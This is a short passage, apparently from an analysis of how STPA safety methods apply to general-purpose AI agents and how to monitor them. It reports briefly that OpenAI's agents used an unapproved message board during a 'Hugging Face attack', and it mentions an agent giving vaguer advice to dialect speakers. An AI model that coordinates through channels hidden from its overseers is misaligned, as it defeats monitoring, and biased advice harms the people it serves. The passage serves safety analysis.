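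The search for shared causes and the check for side effects carry over to general-purpose agents, but the control diagram may be incomplete. STPA represents relationships as control and feedback, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that this captures collaboration and social influence between agents poorly. None of their three cases involved a general-purpose agent. A diagram of the approved connections would have omitted the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face attack. Monitoring for agents therefore has to look for unexpected channels as well as errors on known tasks.

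Permission limits are also less useful for fairness than for preventing drastic actions. The hospital can prevent an agent from deleting records, but no permission setting will stop it from giving vaguer advice to people who write in dialect. To detect that, the hospital still has to compare the agent's advice across dialects after every update.
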